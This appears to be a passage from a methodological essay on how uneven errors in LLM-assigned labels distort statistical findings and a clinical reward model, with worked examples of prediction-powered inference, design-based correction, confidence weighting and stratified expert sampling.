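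Random labels obscure nearly every real difference between two groups but rarely produce a false one, because the errors fall equally on both groups. GPT-4o's labels were much more accurate, yet they produced three times as many false differences. In some of these cases, the difference in the human labels had fallen just short of significance. But the error rate stayed high further from the significance threshold too, and on several tasks LLM labels led to more wrong conclusions than equally accurate labels with random errors. This suggests the models' mistakes were unevenly spread between the groups.

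High accuracy therefore gave limited protection. On one task with 489 essays, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 93% and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. In an invented clinical example, two groups of 500 patients each have a true rate of good recovery of 60%, and a model mislabels 7% of the summaries in each group. If every error in the first group counts a poor recovery as good, and every error in the second does the reverse, the measured rates become 67% and 53%. The model is 93% accurate in both groups, yet it produces a highly significant difference where none exists.

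Close agreement between human annotators did not predict more reliable conclusions either. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false difference. A team runs a similar risk if it tries several scoring prompts and keeps the one whose reward looks best.

The models in the study are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. But increasing Llama's size from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters lowered its rate of wrong conclusions only from 36.6% to 31.6%.

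### Random error in comparisons

CN-PR learns from comparisons between patients, and random mistakes affect these in a predictable way. Let P be the probability that a correct label puts stay *i* ahead of stay *j*, and suppose that each label has a probability *e* of being reversed, whoever the patients are. Stay *i* then comes out ahead if the label was in its favour and survived, or was against it and got reversed:

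$$P' = P(1-e) + (1-P)e = (1-2e)P + e$$

With a 10% error rate, a probability of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.58. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16, but the order stays the same as long as *e* is below one half. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, a theoretical paper from 2025, has the same limit of one half, but its guarantee covers a class of loss functions that excludes the logistic loss used in CN-PR.

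Random error can do harm even when it keeps the order. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) studies policies that learn directly from comparisons. Reversing a random fraction *e* of the comparisons multiplies the average training signal by 1 − 2*e* without reducing the noise around it, so a 25% error rate halves the signal. In Yu's experiments, random reversals at that rate made training collapse, but errors at the same rate did little damage when they were concentrated among near ties.

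That is somewhat encouraging for CN-PR, although CN-PR, unlike Yu's method, fits a reward first. A one-point error in one patient's score can create or break a tie, but one-point errors reverse the order of a 5 and a 4 only if both scores are wrong.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models trained on graded labels. Performance hardly changed when the researchers shifted the labels systematically. Replacing half the labels with arbitrary ones lowered accuracy moderately, to 0.757 on one benchmark and 0.629 on another.

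### Differential error in comparisons

A shift that affects only some patients is much more harmful. Take two groups of equal size, A and B, whose hospital stays went equally well. In each group, half the patients deserve a 5 and half a 4. The model scores group A correctly but puts everyone in group B a point too low, perhaps because of how their doctors write. Comparing a random patient from each group gives these results:

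| Result | Correct scores | Model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patient from A ahead | 25% | 75% |
| Tie | 50% | 25% |
| Patient from B ahead | 25% | 0% |

Once CN-PR discards the ties, group A wins every remaining comparison, although it should win half. Requiring a gap of at least two points doesn't help, because only pairs scored 5 and 3 remain, and group A wins those too.

As in the sickle cell example, the error can affect the policy if the groups received different treatment. Suppose 70% of group B and 30% of group A got small volumes of fluid, and volume made no difference to recovery. Patients given small volumes then score 3.8 on average, and those given large volumes score 4.2. Unless the network can infer a patient's group from their readings, it will learn to reward larger volumes.

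Overall agreement may not reveal this. If group B made up a tenth of the patients, and the model scored all of them wrong and everyone else correctly, its exact agreement with experts would still be 90%. By comparison, CN-PR's scorer reached 72% in its check on 150 summaries.

### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to combine many machine labels with a few expert ones. For an average, the method takes the mean of all the machine labels and subtracts the mean error that experts find in their sample:

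$$\text{corrected estimate} = \text{mean LLM label} - \text{mean of (LLM label} - \text{expert label)}$$

Suppose a model labels 10,000 patient summaries and marks 60% of them "recovered well". Experts then read 200 of the summaries, chosen at random. They disagree with the "recovered well" label in 20 cases (10%) and find a good recovery that the model missed in another 10 (5%). The model's rate is therefore 5 points too high in this sample, and the corrected estimate for all the summaries is 55%.

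The 95% margin of error combines the uncertainty from both sets of labels:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.1475}{200} + \frac{0.24}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.054$$

Here 0.1475 is the variance of the model's errors (0.15 − 0.05²) and 0.24 is the variance of its labels (0.6 × 0.4). The corrected result is 55%, plus or minus about 5 points. Without the correction, researchers would report 60%, plus or minus 1 point. That interval looks precise but excludes the better estimate of 55%.

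The 200 expert labels alone would give a margin of about 7 points. Adding the model's labels reduces it to 5.4 points, which would take about 325 expert readings to reach without the model. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small expert sample. Labelling a million more summaries with the model would only reduce the margin to 5.3 points, whereas a margin of 2 points would require about 1,840 expert readings.

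If the model is inaccurate, the basic method can give a less precise estimate than the expert labels alone. With error rates of 15% in each direction, the margin of error would be 7.7 percentage points. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem by estimating from the data how much to rely on the model's labels.

The method makes no assumption about how accurate the model is, but the expert sample must represent all the summaries. If clinicians read only short, simple summaries on which the model makes no mistakes, the estimated error will be zero and the wrong 60% will go uncorrected. The sample must also be separate from any data used to build the labelling system. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same cases to train a model and to correct it makes the errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. Using the expert sample to choose the best of several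 prompts would have a similar effect.

The 5-point correction was calculated from this set of patients and may be wrong for another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead uses *sensitivity* and *specificity*, here the shares of good and poor recoveries that the model labels correctly. In the example, these are 100 of 110 (91%) and 70 of 90 (78%), and correcting with them also gives 55%. At a hospital where 80% of patients recover well, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would report about 77%. Subtracting 5 points would make that estimate worse, but correcting with the two rates would give 80%. This works only if the two rates are the same at the new hospital.

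### Design-based supervised learning

Researchers often want to know how recovery varies with treatment or patient group, which calls for a regression. For this, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose *design-based supervised learning*. It gives each record a corrected label:

$$\tilde{y} = \hat{g} + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(y - \hat{g})$$

In this formula, ĝ is a prediction of the expert's label based on the LLM label and other information about the record. R is 1 if an expert read the record and 0 otherwise, y is the expert's label, and π is the probability that the researchers would choose that record for an expert to read.

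Suppose 1,000 similar records each have a prediction of 0.9 for a good recovery, but the true rate is 0.8. Experts read 2% of them, or 20. The 980 unread records keep the value 0.9. If 16 of the 20 patients recovered well, their records each get 0.9 + 0.1/0.02 = 5.9, and the other four each get 0.9 − 0.9/0.02 = −44.1. The average over all 1,000 is exactly 0.8. A corrected label of −44.1 is meaningless for one patient, but the errors cancel when a regression averages over many.

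The researchers must know π, the probability that an expert reads a given record, for every record. It must never be zero, but it can be higher for some kinds of record than for others. The correction then holds even for differential error, because the expert readings show how the error varies with the factors in the regression.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated the share of real texts that contained misinformation. Intervals based on LLM labels with 77.6% accuracy contained the true share 0.6% of the time. Correcting for label error with 100 expert labels raised this to 96.2%.

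Estimating a regression takes more expert labels than estimating a simple proportion. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets and found both unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Above that number, both gave estimates that were closer on average to those from a fully expert-labelled dataset than estimates from the expert sample alone. Design-based supervised learning performed better on average, but on one dataset it did worse than using the expert labels alone.

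Baumann and colleagues found correction less useful. Corrected estimates showed far fewer false differences, but they missed real ones up to 60 percentage points more often than estimates from an uncorrected mixture of human and LLM labels. Using 1,000 human labels alone led to the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%. The studies disagree partly because Audinet de Pieuchon's team measured how far an estimate was from the right value, while Baumann's team checked whether it reached statistical significance. A corrected estimate can be close to the right value and still not be significant, because its confidence interval is wide enough to reflect the actual uncertainty.

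### Extending the correction to a reward

The guarantees for prediction-powered inference cover averages, regressions and other problems with a convex loss (roughly, one with a single valley). They don't cover a neural reward network, whose errors affect a policy trained to maximize reward.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training a language model on preferences. They calculate the training loss with all the AI labels, then subtract an estimate of how much those labels distort it, based on pairs that have both AI and human labels. To test the method, they reversed 40% of the preference labels and restored the correct ones for 20% of the pairs. The trained model wrote movie reviews, and a classifier judged whether they were more positive than the original model's. Training on the mixed labels gave a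 win rate of 83.9%. The correction raised it to 93.3%, close to the 96.1% from entirely correct labels.

The researchers chose the reversed labels at random, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles differential error, although their theory allows for it. The movie-review test also used GPT-4o-mini in place of human raters. *DeDPO* (2026) reports similar success with image generators, where its correction beat plain training on synthetic labels and matched or exceeded training on human labels alone.

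Tan and colleagues could correct CN-PR's loss in this way by comparing expert and LLM scores for the same patients. A sample of 150 patients gives 11,175 pairs, but each patient appears in 149 of them, so one unusual case affects many comparisons. A group that makes up a tenth of the cohort would contribute only about 15 patients. Such a sample might correct a large error across a whole group, but not a subtle one that occurs only with certain doses in certain patients.

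If the researchers know which group the model scores too low, they can estimate the average error in that group and adjust the group's scores before forming pairs. In the example above, adding a point to every score in group B would fix the problem. They can also use the expert sample to check whether the finished reward tracks expert scores equally well in each group. This check requires far fewer labels than correcting the training, but it only detects the problem.

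Correction is harder when the policy is a language model, because its answers change during training. Xia and colleagues give more weight to the human-labelled answers that the current model is likely to write. This weighting fails if training produces a kind of answer that is almost absent from the expert sample, as can happen with reward hacking. Experts would then have to grade new answers as training continues.

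### Weighting labels by stated confidence

A cheaper method is to have the model output a confidence for each score and to give low-confidence scores less weight. This requires good *calibration*, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the scores with 80% confidence are correct. At a minimum, confidence has to be higher for correct scores than for wrong ones.

Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 labels right. If its confidence is 0.9 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong, weighting each label by confidence reduces the wrong labels' share of the total weight from 15% to 5.6%. If its confidence is 0.9 when it is right and 0.88 when it is wrong, the wrong labels' share only falls to 14.7%.

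Evidence from medical tasks mostly resembles the second case. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between confidence and accuracy was at most 0.124, and the models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of their worst errors. That figure was 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 93.8% for GPT-4o mini, both older models. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) worked on improving calibration for questions about medical images, but stated confidence still could not separate right from wrong answers on questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning. It tested two small models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters.

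*A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (2025) is closer to scoring notes because its models rated texts against CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials. Two 27-billion-parameter models, one trained on medical data, had average confidence of around 84%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy was more than 74 percentage points for both. Their accuracy therefore seems to have been around 10% or less, so the researchers may have used an unusually strict measure of performance. The medical model was only slightly better calibrated than the general one.

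Newer and larger models can still be poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on general questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse on calibration than a baseline that guesses at random and states the confidence appropriate to a random guess.

Weighting scores by the model's confidence wouldn't remove a differential error, even if that confidence were well calibrated. If the model scores group B a point too low, halving the weight of those scores still leaves them a point too low and also reduces that group's influence on the policy.

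The model's confidence may be more useful for choosing which summaries experts read. Design-based supervised learning lets researchers pick uncertain cases more often, as long as they record each case's probability of selection and give cases where the model is confident some chance of being picked. The gain may be small, since Baumann and colleagues found only minor differences between ways of choosing the human sample.

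### Designing the expert sample

The number of summaries experts should read depends on the smallest error that would matter. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's scores, relative to experts' scores, are lower for one group of patients than for everyone else. Assume the group makes up a tenth of the patients and the model is one point off in 28% of cases, too high as often as too low.

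| Expert sample | Patients from the group | Margin of error for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 at random | 15 | ±0.28 |
| 150, half from the group | 75 | ±0.17 |
| 400, half from the group | 200 | ±0.10 |

A random sample of 150 could easily miss a bias of a quarter of a point. Dividing the patients into *strata*, or subgroups, and sampling a set number from each gives a better estimate for the same amount of work. For CN-PR, the strata should include groups whose notes are more likely to contain judgmental or copied text, and patients who died, since few of them would appear in a small random sample. The strata should also cover high and low doses among similarly ill patients, because an error that varies with the dose is the most likely to change what the policy recommends.

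Overall estimates must then weight each stratum by its share of the cohort. Suppose patients who died make up 15% of the cohort but half of the sample, and the model scores their notes 0.4 points too high while scoring survivors' notes correctly. The unweighted average error is 0.2 points, but the correct figure for the cohort is 0.06.

Experts should score each case without seeing the model's score or justification, because seeing either could pull their score towards the model's. At least two experts should read each case independently. Their scores will contain errors too, and a third expert may not have time to settle every case. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose having the third expert review a random subset with known probabilities, for example 80% of the disagreements and 10% of the agreements. The subset includes some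 agreements because two readers can make the same mistake. In their experiments, this gave estimates with 10% to 17% less error than using only the cases the third expert had reviewed. They developed the method for yes-or-no labels, so it would need adapting to a five-point score.

What the experts read matters as much as how many cases they score. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that correction methods assume an expert can determine the right label from the text. If experts read only the summary, an omission, such as a failure to mention late antibiotics, won't count as an error. At least some of the experts should therefore score the stay from the full chart. A third expert can't correct a bias that all the clinicians share, such as giving lower scores to patients whom the notes call noncompliant.

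Researchers should repeat the comparison with expert labels whenever they change the scoring model or its prompt, because the new scorer may make different errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly points out that a judge used to compare several models may make different errors on each model's answers, so researchers need to justify using a single correction for all of them.

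If only the scorer changes, researchers can repeat the check without new expert readings by running the new scorer on the same summaries and comparing its scores with the experts' existing ones. They need new summaries scored by experts if they used the old ones to choose the scorer's new prompt, or if the notes change, for instance when a hospital starts drafting its summaries with AI.
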